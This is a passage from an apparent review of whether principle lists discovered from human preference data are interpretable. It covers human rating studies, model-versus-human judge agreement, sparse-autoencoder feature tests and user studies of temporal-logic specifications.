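GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of votes. Without it, average agreement rises to about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9%, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The instructions may also have lowered agreement, because they told the models to pick a response even when uncertain. A person who could answer "not applicable" more freely might vote more consistently.

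Still, these figures undermine the inference in Inverse Constitutional AI from how models read a principle to how people read it. If language models interpret the same wording this differently, there is little reason to assume that any one of them reads it as a person would.

### Better scores, longer sentences

ICAI+ tries to repair principles before they reach the list. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and discards those with very low coverage or with accuracy below about 55%. If a principle's accuracy is only slightly higher, a language model receives examples where it succeeded and failed and rewrites it, often by adding an exception. This continues until there are 50 principles to choose from.

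The revision raised the language model's accuracy by only one point and the majority vote's by almost four, so the majority vote nearly caught up. Agreement between the two rose to 78.4%, or about 0.57 after correction. This is useful because a developer could replace the language model with a simple vote count and lose very little accuracy. Agreement between models hardly changed. They voted alike 73.0% of the time, up from 72.2%, and agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied.

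The new ICAI+ principles may be harder for people to understand. The original method produced sentences such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity." One ICAI+ principle is to select accurate instructions that the user can act on, unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case accuracy should come first. It is unclear when this exception would apply or what it would change. Another is to select the response with the most correct and complete essential information, which is close to selecting the better response. Clifford and colleagues consider the new principles less ambiguous but more complex. Only readers could judge whether the reduced ambiguity is worth the added complexity.

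They had no human readers, and they say that human interpretability is one of the qualities of a list that are hard to measure. The table shows what each group of developers has claimed and checked.

| Method | What its developers claim | Machine check | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | Short, interpretable lists that help explain preferences | Reconstruction accuracy; transfer of one list to other models | None with readers |
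| Revised Inverse Constitutional AI (Henneking and Beger) | Human-readable lists with more general principles | Reconstruction accuracy; model-rated similarity to known rules | None with readers |
| What's In My Human Feedback? (Movva and colleagues) | Human-interpretable features that capture most of the predictable preference | Fidelity of descriptions; prediction of choices; model-judged match with annotators' reasons | Three outside researchers rated 47 descriptions |
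| C3AI (Kyrychenko and colleagues) | Smaller, effective sets of existing principles | Agreement with human choices; graph analysis; safety tests | The researchers checked the wording of 185 principles |
| Values in the Wild (Huang and colleagues) | Extracted values that accurately represent conversations | Comparison of results across Claude models | Six reviewers judged outputs for 80 conversations, with no test of agreement |
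| ICAI+ (Clifford and colleagues) | Broader, less ambiguous principles that depend less on the executor | Reconstruction accuracy; agreement between executors and between models | None with readers |

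## What happens when people judge discovered principles?

Bell and colleagues asked 101 people to judge two discovered lists of principles or single principles from them. One list came from the older Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) and the other from their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which starts from what people wrote rather than what they chose. Participants who compared whole lists strongly preferred the GCAI list, but those who saw one principle at a time rated ICAI's principles slightly higher.

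### Building a list from what people wrote

Written reasons can show why an annotator preferred a reply, as in the exchange about a "flurk" in a "glooben". The winning reply has 53 words and the losing one 21, so a program given only the choice could sensibly propose a rule favouring detail. But the annotator's reasons support a rule about tone. The annotator called the winner only "slightly better", praised its considerate, open tone, and found the other reply a little snarky, partly because it told the user to rephrase "in English".

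GCAI takes half of its principles from notes like this one, in a dataset called HelpSteer2. The other half come from the PRISM survey, in which people described how an AI should behave before they talked to any model. Bell and colleagues wanted both sources because annotators have little reason to mention a rule that models already follow. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 notes and 10.7% of the PRISM statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

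To process the notes, a language model rewrites each one as one or more general principles. A clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings, and a model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group. (Inverse Constitutional AI picks one at random.) A model then votes with each summary on the recorded pairs, which gives the principle a score:

`score = correct votes / (applicable votes + 9)`

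The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that seldom apply. A principle that is right on 9 of 10 pairs scores 9/19, or 0.47, while one that is right on 600 of 1,000 scores 600/1,009, or 0.59. The underlying data come from people, but which principles are kept still depends on how a language model interprets each one.

The PRISM statements have no choices to predict. A model splits each statement into separate principles, and the program clusters them using a method designed to represent different groups of values in proportion. It then ranks the clusters by how close together their members' embeddings are, as a proxy for consensus. This proxy is doubtful because principles that repeat the same platitude form a tight cluster, while those that express a shared concern in different words form a loose one.

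The final list contains five principles from each source, including "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. Five of the ten rules it produced call for detail, elaboration or comprehensiveness.

### Whole lists and single principles

In the survey about whole lists, 51 adults in the United States saw both lists in random order and said which they preferred.

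| Question | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the older method's list | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Here "coherence" means that the principles on a list don't contradict one another, not that each is about one idea. Bell and colleagues report that the grounded list had a 74% win rate on coherence, excluding ties. With ties included, only about half of the participants considered it more coherent.

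Participants personally preferred the grounded list by 41 to 10, which is too lopsided to be luck. However, this doesn't show that the annotators' notes caused the preference, because half of the grounded list came from PRISM, which the older method did not use. Participants' comments suggest that the added content mattered. Factual accuracy was the most common theme, in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference, and the older method's list has no rule about it. Bell and colleagues also report that all 70 comments mentioning safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list, although their table of themes shows at most 48 such mentions. A list built only from the HelpSteer2 notes would have separated the two influences. The study also tested only one list per method, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

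The survey had no question about which list was easier to understand. Some people raised the subject themselves, and in five comments they favoured the older method's list because it was more concise or easier to interpret.

The other 50 participants each rated six principles, three from each list, without seeing the rest. About 15 people rated each principle, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

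| Statement about the principle | Older method | Grounded method | Interval for the difference (grounded minus older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I personally agree with it | 4.57 | 4.44 | -0.31 to 0.04 |
| It is appropriate for governing AI | 4.44 | 4.39 | -0.22 to 0.12 |
| Moral grounding | 3.96 | 3.90 | -0.25 to 0.13 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.08 | -0.43 to -0.07 |
| Generality | 4.40 | 4.34 | -0.24 to 0.12 |
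| Clarity | 4.18 | 4.02 | -0.38 to 0.06 |
| Feasibility | 4.31 | 4.23 | -0.24 to 0.10 |
| Constancy | 4.40 | 4.27 | -0.29 to 0.02 |
| Faithfulness | 4.15 | 3.97 | -0.35 to -0.01 |

Bell and colleagues write that there was no significant difference on six of the last seven qualities, which implies one exception. Their intervals show two, since those for fairness and faithfulness both exclude zero. Both differences favour the older method. The evidence is fragile, because seven comparisons give chance several opportunities. If these are 95% intervals, a standard correction for that would leave fairness barely significant and faithfulness not significant. (Faithfulness here means that a principle is hard to distort or misuse. The survey did not ask whether it matched the annotators' reasons.)

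The older method scored higher on all nine averages, which is hard to reconcile with the preferences for whole lists. On moral grounding, 43 people preferred the grounded list and two the other, yet the older method's principles scored slightly higher individually. Bell and colleagues conclude that a list is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that someone reading a single principle can't see what the list lacks. "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" is a good rule, and a rater has no reason to mark it down just because the other nine rules don't mention honesty either. Raters also can't see repetition when they read principles one at a time.

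### What a clarity rating measures

The clarity question comes closest to measuring interpretability. It defines a clear principle as one whose wording and intent are "interpretable and unambiguous". Both methods averaged above 4 on it, which seems to support their developers' claims.

But such high averages leave little room to distinguish a good principle from an excellent one, and the survey included no deliberately bad principles for comparison. Newman and colleagues' raters saw some lists of words that made no sense, so a high score separated coherent topics from incoherent ones. In this survey, every item was a fluent sentence recommending something most people want. "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user" scored 4.09 for clarity, although nearly every assistant is supposed to do this.

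The ratings of individual principles are puzzling. "Use polite, informative language without oversimplification" had the highest clarity score, 4.62, although it makes three demands that can conflict. "Consistently offer factual and accurate information" scored only 3.77. Perhaps some raters reasonably wondered who decides what is accurate. With so few raters per principle, the difference may also be partly noise.

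Raters' approval of a principle may also have affected its clarity score. They said whether they agreed with each principle just before they judged its clarity, and psychologists have long known that an overall impression can affect ratings of specific qualities. Someone who likes a rule may be slower to notice that it is vague.

A high clarity score also doesn't show that readers interpret a principle the same way. "Prioritize natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" had the second-highest overall score, 4.55. Suppose a user asks what to pack for a week in Norway. Response A is a chatty paragraph about layers and wet socks, and Response B is a plain checklist. One reader votes for A because it sounds natural, another votes for B because chattiness from a machine seems fake, and a third answers "not applicable" because they don't consider a checklist a rigid constraint.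 All three could sincerely have given the principle a 5 for clarity, and only their votes would reveal the disagreement.

People often overestimate how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how they work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Ratings fell much less for facts and for procedures such as cooking a dish. Using a principle is more like following a procedure than explaining a mechanism, so the finding may not fully apply. It is still a reason to have people use a principle before asking them whether it is clear. Doogan and Buntine similarly had experts write labels instead of asking whether they could.

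People can also prefer one description of themselves over another even when it predicts their choices no better. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model suggest reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. In two experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 choices between films. After every choice, one group saw the program's guesses about their preferences and could keep or remove each guess. At the end, they compared two profiles of themselves, one that used these edits and one based only on their choices.

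| Choices | Change in accuracy from the edits | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 percentage points | +0.47 |
| Films | -0.7 percentage points | +1.07 |

Preference is the average rating on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the edited profile. For films, people preferred the edited profile more than twice as strongly as they did for dilemmas, although the edits did not improve prediction. They may have recognised their own corrections. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers calculated accuracy with settings they tuned afterward, while participants saw profiles made with the original settings. Still, the result shows why approval of a discovered description is poor evidence that the description is usable.

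A model restricted to the discovered dimensions predicted choices 8.1 points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than a model restricted to the same number of random directions. Wojtowicz and colleagues had participants practise applying single dimensions, with immediate feedback on whether they were right. This is close to an application test, but they used it as training. They also discovered dimensions for chatbot responses, which is the case most like a principle set, but tested those only by computer.

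### Are stated reasons the true reasons?

Bell and colleagues consider their principles more faithful because they come from annotators' own explanations. This assumes that annotators know why they chose as they did. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, people often give a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and that theory may be wrong. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

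Later research supports a less pessimistic view. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises experiments that compared the weight people said they gave to each piece of information with the weight their judgements implied. People had some insight into their own judgements, but it was incomplete, and estimates of its extent depended on how it was measured.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in PRISM. Its participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and later scored responses from 21 models on a 100-point scale. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

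Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Among replies to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features held constant. People also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. An annotator who says they chose a response because it was more informative may therefore be describing a real impression without realising that length helped create it.

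People who said factuality mattered most to them did not give noticeably more weight to the researchers' textual measure of it, a count of numbers and capitalised words. The same was true on average across all seven qualities. But people did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on the qualities they themselves valued. The textual measures were crude, so the first result may reflect flaws in the measures more than a lack of self-knowledge.

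Specific comments were also informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and this held when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. A request about length didn't detectably predict the weight the person had given length in that conversation, but with at most four responses to compare per conversation, a real link would be hard to detect. A comment may still be a better guide to someone's general tastes than to a particular choice.

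The annotator's note about the "flurk" is good evidence of what the annotator noticed, but length may also have influenced the choice. The winning reply was two and a half times as long as the other, and the annotator would probably have written the same note whether or not that mattered. Researchers could test this by making both replies the same length and checking whether people still preferred the more considerate one.

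The notes may also reflect the task the annotators were given. Bell and colleagues print one note divided into comments on "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which looks more like a completed form than a recollection.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the list. A company that wants rules its users would endorse can reasonably start from stated reasons, even if those reasons did not cause the choices. A researcher looking for hidden biases in a dataset needs the causes, and an annotator who was swayed by length is unlikely to mention it. GCAI's scoring step helps somewhat because it favours principles that predict choices, but a rule about being informative could still score well because it tracks length. The same caution applies to Movva and colleagues' check, which judged faithfulness against annotators' explanations.

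### When people apply the principles

Some of the same researchers came closer to an application test in *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used hand-written principles. In this method, a language model checks its own response against a list of principles and revises it. GPT-4.1 scored the results, and the researchers recruited 50 people to see whether human scores would be similar. Participants read model responses and scored how well each one followed each principle, from 1 ("completely violates") to 5 ("completely conforms").

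There were two lists of principles, one for each collection of prompts. The researchers deliberately chose difficult and unusual principles, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism" and "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". Readers can check fairly easily whether a response contains a historical parallel, but they could well disagree about what counts as anthropocentrism.

| List | Average difference between two people's scores | Average difference between a person's and the model's scores | Two people agree on violations | A person and the model agree on violations |
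|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | 0.94 | 1.03 | 85% | 89% |
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | 1.09 | 0.71 | 80% | 81% |

For the last two columns, the researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as violations and all other scores as conforming. They conclude that the model's judgements are reasonably consistent with people's. On this evidence, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

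It is harder to tell how well people agreed, because the percentages aren't corrected for chance. If two people each saw a violation in 30% of cases, they would agree 58% of the time by guessing, and the 85% would become 0.64 after correction, which is good agreement. If they each saw violations in only 10% of cases, guessing would produce 82% agreement, and the same 85% would become only 0.17. The 80% for the other list would then be worse than guessing. Both rates are plausible, since the model's estimate of the violation rate in the main experiment ranged from 2% to 47%.

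The differences in scores have the same problem. Two people choosing at random, with all five scores equally likely, would differ by 1.6 points on average. The observed differences of 0.94 and 1.09 are clearly smaller, but if most responses conform and most scores are 4s and 5s, people would differ by much less than 1.6 even without reading anything.

The task was also easier in one respect than applying a principle to a preference pair, where a vote depends on comparing the two responses. Two readers can agree that both responses are polite, and give each a 4, but disagree about which is *more* polite.

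Comparable tests of discovered principles are hard to find. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) revise Inverse Constitutional AI by having a language model debate each choice as several invented characters, then drawing principles from the arguments. They describe the principles as "clearer and more comprehensive" and report better predictions of preferences in creative writing tasks. They also report that language models acting as annotators preferred their lists. Clifford and colleagues found that such models vote differently on more than a quarter of pairs when they apply the same principle, so their preference is weak evidence of what human readers would find clear.

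## Can a language model take the place of human readers?

A model is far cheaper than a panel of people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, low-priced language models apply written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and dialogues, a task much like applying a principle. Each model made 5,003 judgements, which cost about $2 to $20 and took from 14 minutes to an hour and three quarters. Hoyle and colleagues paid people about $2,000 to judge 300 topics. A developer who used a model as the reader could test every version of a list instead of one.

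If one language model grades principles that a second wrote and a third applied, the test may be circular. If all three took "respect" to mean courtesy, the scores would be high and nobody would discover that some people read it differently. Clifford and colleagues found that models do often disagree about a principle, but people may not disagree in the same places.

Researchers have hardly tested model judges of principle sets against people. The closest evidence comes from work on topics and on descriptions of features inside neural networks, and even there researchers use people only as an occasional check. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods in which a language model describes what part of another model responds to. It lists ten studies that scored descriptions by how well a second model could use them to predict the part's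 activity. It also lists seven studies that used human judgements, but only one of those studies had people judge readability.

Feldhus and Kopf suggest two reasons. Getting people to describe what a component does is difficult and expensive when it responds to several unrelated things, and researchers in this field mostly write explanations for experts who are debugging a model. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high prediction score may reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

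### Equal scores on different topics

A language model can be as accurate as people overall and still not be a substitute for them, because it may succeed on different topics. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial in which ChatGPT was given the 300 topics that Hoyle and colleagues' workers had judged. ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruder words and people had found 71.2%, but their results across topics correlated at only 0.36. The correlation was 0.64 between groups of people and 0.40 between people and NPMI at its best settings.

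ChatGPT did better at rating topics on a three-point scale, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, against a human ceiling of 0.65. Stammbach and colleagues recommended using models to judge coherence but urged users to keep checking topics by hand. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but it is still easy to make the mistake of comparing only averages.

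### Four texts and an intruder

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intruder test to sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small language model. In each trial, a program picks one of ten bands of activation strength and draws four short excerpts that activate a feature within that band. It adds a fifth excerpt that activates other features but not this one. The words that activate the feature are highlighted in the four excerpts, and randomly chosen words are highlighted in the fifth. The judge has to find the excerpt that doesn't activate the feature, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

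People found the intruder in 65% of trials over 56 features, or 0.56 after correction for guessing. In the strongest bands they found it in 78%, or about 0.73. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Readers may likewise agree about a principle when one response is blatantly ruder than the other, but agree less when the difference is slight. A test that uses only striking examples would then make a principle look clearer than it is.

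Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. In a smaller comparison of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Claude therefore agreed with one person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other, but each feature had only three to five trials. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and they mostly scored higher than Claude. They found this reassuring because it suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

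The four larger models in the study correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91 and with people at 0.77 to 0.84. Habits the models share could explain the gap, but so could noise. People did only 10 to 20 trials per feature while the models did 100, so the human scores were less precise and would correlate less with any other set of scores.

A judge can also find the intruder for a shallow reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran an intruder test on features from a model that predicts protein structure. The language model found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that only compared which amino acids were highlighted found it 36.3% of the time, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with the rule. A group of preference pairs might likewise pass because all its conversations are about cooking,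 regardless of what the annotators were choosing for.

### What happens when the words come back

Paulo and Belrose deliberately left out written explanations. An explanation may score badly because the feature is muddled or because a model described a clear feature badly, and the score depends on the prompts used to write the explanation. They also doubt that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

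This is sensible for features, which exist whether or not anyone describes them, but a principle set consists only of sentences. An intruder test without words could show that the choices behind a principle belong together, but someone would still have to test the principle itself.

Model scores correlated less strongly with human scores when the model worked from descriptions. In one method, a model reads a description of a feature and predicts whether a text activates it. Those scores correlated at 0.50 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for the model's own intruder scores. When the model judged whether particular highlighted words activated the feature, the correlation was 0.69. Part of the drop must come from comparing different tasks, since the people never worked from descriptions.

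### How a 97% match can give a correlation of 0.74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people work from descriptions. Three annotators each studied texts that activate a feature, wrote a sentence about what the texts had in common, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions across 30 features. GPT-5 mini made predictions for the same texts using descriptions written by a language model, and its predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time. But when Jin and colleagues scored each feature by how often the predictions were right, the model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.74 with people's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

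The match rate compares predictions on individual texts, while the correlation compares scores across features. A match of 97.3% leaves about 12 differences in 450 predictions, and each one changes a feature's score by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. That is a large change here, because the model's scores averaged about 92% and most features probably had 13 to 15 correct predictions out of 15. A difference on one text can move a feature from the top of the ranking to the middle. If the features' scores had ranged from very low to perfect, the same 12 differences would hardly have affected the correlation.

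Chance explains little of the agreement between GPT-5 mini and people. In one printed example, six of the 15 texts (40%) contain a word for a round shape. If the model and a person each picked 40% of texts at random, they would agree 52% of the time, and the observed 97.3% agreement would still be 0.94 after correcting for chance. GPT-5 mini was an excellent substitute for people on predictions like these, partly because the predictions are easy. It was less reliable at identifying the worst features, which a developer needs to know to prune a list.

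### Experts as the human standard

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders to review 40 features. Each feature came with a proposed link between what activates it and what it makes the model output. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute". The researchers rated each link's plausibility from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's scores or each other's ratings. A rating of 4 or more was a pass.

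The two researchers agreed on 92.5% of passes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (kappa corrects for chance agreement). The model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with one researcher on 95.0% and with the other on 92.5%. The researchers agreed less when they had to classify the link as the same meaning, a shift in meaning or no connection. They chose the same label for 70% of features, a kappa of 0.58. Applying a principle is more like classifying a link than approving an explanation.

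Such raters may also be poor substitutes for ordinary readers. People who have examined many features know what typical ones look like and can make sense of a clumsy description. They may also have learned the same conventions as whoever wrote the judge's instructions. Jin and colleagues required only high-school-level English, so their annotators were closer to the general public, though they too came from a university. High agreement between specialists doesn't show that a principle set will make sense to others who may need to understand it, such as a manager or a user who wants to object to a rule.

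Experts can also be much stricter than a model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that change how strongly a model's replies express a personality trait such as extraversion. A language model and three psychologists judged the same 723 candidates, with the psychologists settling their disagreements by discussion. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138. Both accepted 103. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected 64% of those the model accepted, even though the model was told to reject a feature when unsure. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of the candidates, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.31.

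### Agreement among models

Results from Rao and Callison-Burch show why a developer who distrusts one model gains less than expected by asking several. They compared the three language models and Jev, a cheaper classifier that outputs probabilities instead of text, on seven collections that people had rated on graded scales. The figures are a version of kappa that gives larger errors more weight.

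| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human ratings | One person with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
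| Replies by speakers with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Except on the essays, the judges matched the human ratings about as well as one person matched the others, so they might well pass a test for replacing a single annotator. Yet in every row they agreed more with one another than with people. Noise in the human ratings could explain some of this gap, and so could a difference in strictness, since all four judges gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven collections. But the judges also differed from people in the same way. Where Jev was most confident and differed from the human rating, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

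Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

`effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)`

Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). It was worth 2.0 on a task of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to voting on a preference pair. Kohli's figures for people on the sentence tasks were between 4.0 and 5.8.

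*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less overlap, with an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By Kohli's formula, that panel would count as about 3.5 independent votes. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

### When substitution is defensible

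A developer should first calibrate the model on human answers to the same kind of item. Agreement with people on words for round shapes is little evidence of agreement on a principle such as "natural and authentic expression". The developer should compare answers item by item and include bad principles as well as good ones. Calibration can also rule out a model as a judge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) dropped one of its model-judged measures because the model's agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.48. People also agreed less with one another on that measure, so a better judge might not have solved the problem.

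The test by Omar and colleagues suits this purpose. It collects several people's answers to each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks that agreement within the group does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. With ten principles, though, that means ten items per principle, which could justify using the model on the list as a whole but not relying on its answers about any one principle.

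The judge should also come from a different model family than the models that wrote and applied the principles. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family, because a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one. In Liu and colleagues' system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the explanations, revised them based on its own scores and gave the final scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the links for 250 features, it agreed with only 80.4% of DeepSeek's pass decisions. Agreement was higher in the human check, but that sample was deliberately spread over low, middle and high scores, which makes passes easier to tell from failures.

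Using a model from a different family gives only partial protection, because models from different companies share errors. People should therefore still judge a sample of the cases. The sample should be random and include unanimous cases, because a sample of only the cases on which models disagree or are unsure would miss the mistakes they share. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

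People should also answer before they see what the model said. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model judge's labels matched a human annotator's 92% of the time, but the annotator could see the judge's note on the expected effect and may have been inclined to agree with it.

Even a model that meets these conditions replaces only one reader at a time, as *ProxAnn*'s did. Neither repeated runs of one model nor a panel of models with overlapping errors can measure how much readers differ. A calibrated model can reasonably screen hundreds of candidate principles and discard those that rarely apply or that it can't apply consistently. Several people would then have to vote independently on the remaining principles.

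## How often do claims of interpretability fail when people test them?

If several people voted independently on a list of principles, they might well show that its developers were wrong to call it interpretable. The failure rate would depend on what counts as a failure and on the total by which the number of failures is divided.

Different failure rates can all be correct, depending on what is counted. In an invented example, readers can't understand one of the ten principles on a list, so 10% of the items fail. When the same readers use the list to predict annotators' choices, they get 35% of the pairs wrong. The developers also said that their list was clearer and easier to apply than an older one, but readers find it clearer but no easier to apply, so 50% of the claimed improvements fail. If 50 teams have published such lists and only this one asked readers anything, 98% of the claims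 are untested. Someone could count those as failures too, although some of them may be true.

### Claims that nobody tested

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the untested claims. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. The search returned 18,254 papers in English whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They narrowed these to the 253 that also paired a word such as "human" or "user" with one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

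Three people scored each of the 253 papers. A paper got a 1 if it reported an experiment in which people evaluated the method, and a 0 otherwise. Comparing a method's output with human labels or training a model on data from people did not count. The researchers set aside 16 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers that mentioned people in this way, 128 (54%) scored 1, which is 0.7% of all 18,254 papers.

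The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and counted the other 18,001 as untested. Their search terms do not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The 18,254 also include some papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, where a test with ordinary readers may be unnecessary.

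Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite two reviews that found higher shares. About one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated a method with users, as did eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. The share of tested claims may be closer to a fifth than to a hundredth, at least at the leading conferences, which still leaves most claims untested.

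A claim of interpretability may have failed when someone tested it. Suh and colleagues did not count how many of the 128 studies supported the claim, and they doubt the quality of many. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some only asked people whether they considered a method explainable, or compared the method with an explanation that contained grammatical errors.

Many researchers who didn't test their claims of interpretability assumed that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in natural language. Suh and colleagues object that even brief texts in a reader's own language can be confusing. The same objection applies to principle sets, and several developers of these sets published no test with readers.

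### Rules for robots

Researchers have seriously tested one kind of rule list, the formal specification, which states in mathematical logic what a system must and must not do. Signal temporal logic, a language for writing them, adds time limits, as in "stay at least two squares from every red player for 30 steps, and reach the flag at some point" (an invented example, in English). Programs can learn such rules from examples of behaviour, much as discovery programs learn principles from choices. Their developers often call the learned rules interpretable because every symbol has a fixed meaning and a person can translate it into words.

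In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed a losing plan. Before the test, participants studied the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications and earned extra pay for correct answers.

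Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the score corrected for guessing is about 0.18. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This error is worrying if we rely on people to catch dangerous rules.

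Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

### More practice, same accuracy

A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), examined whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. In its simpler game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any red player, and the red players did not move. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid, so guessing would be right half the time.

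One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". A second group also had to justify each answer by drawing paths on the grid that obeyed the specification. They had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
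| Paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, or 0.30 after correction for guessing. Of the 55 people who completed the experiment, the analysis excluded four who had been asked to think aloud and eight who had given up. Excluding people who give up tends to make rules look easier than they are, but the effect here is probably small, since adding those eight at the guessing rate of 50% would lower the average only to about 63%.

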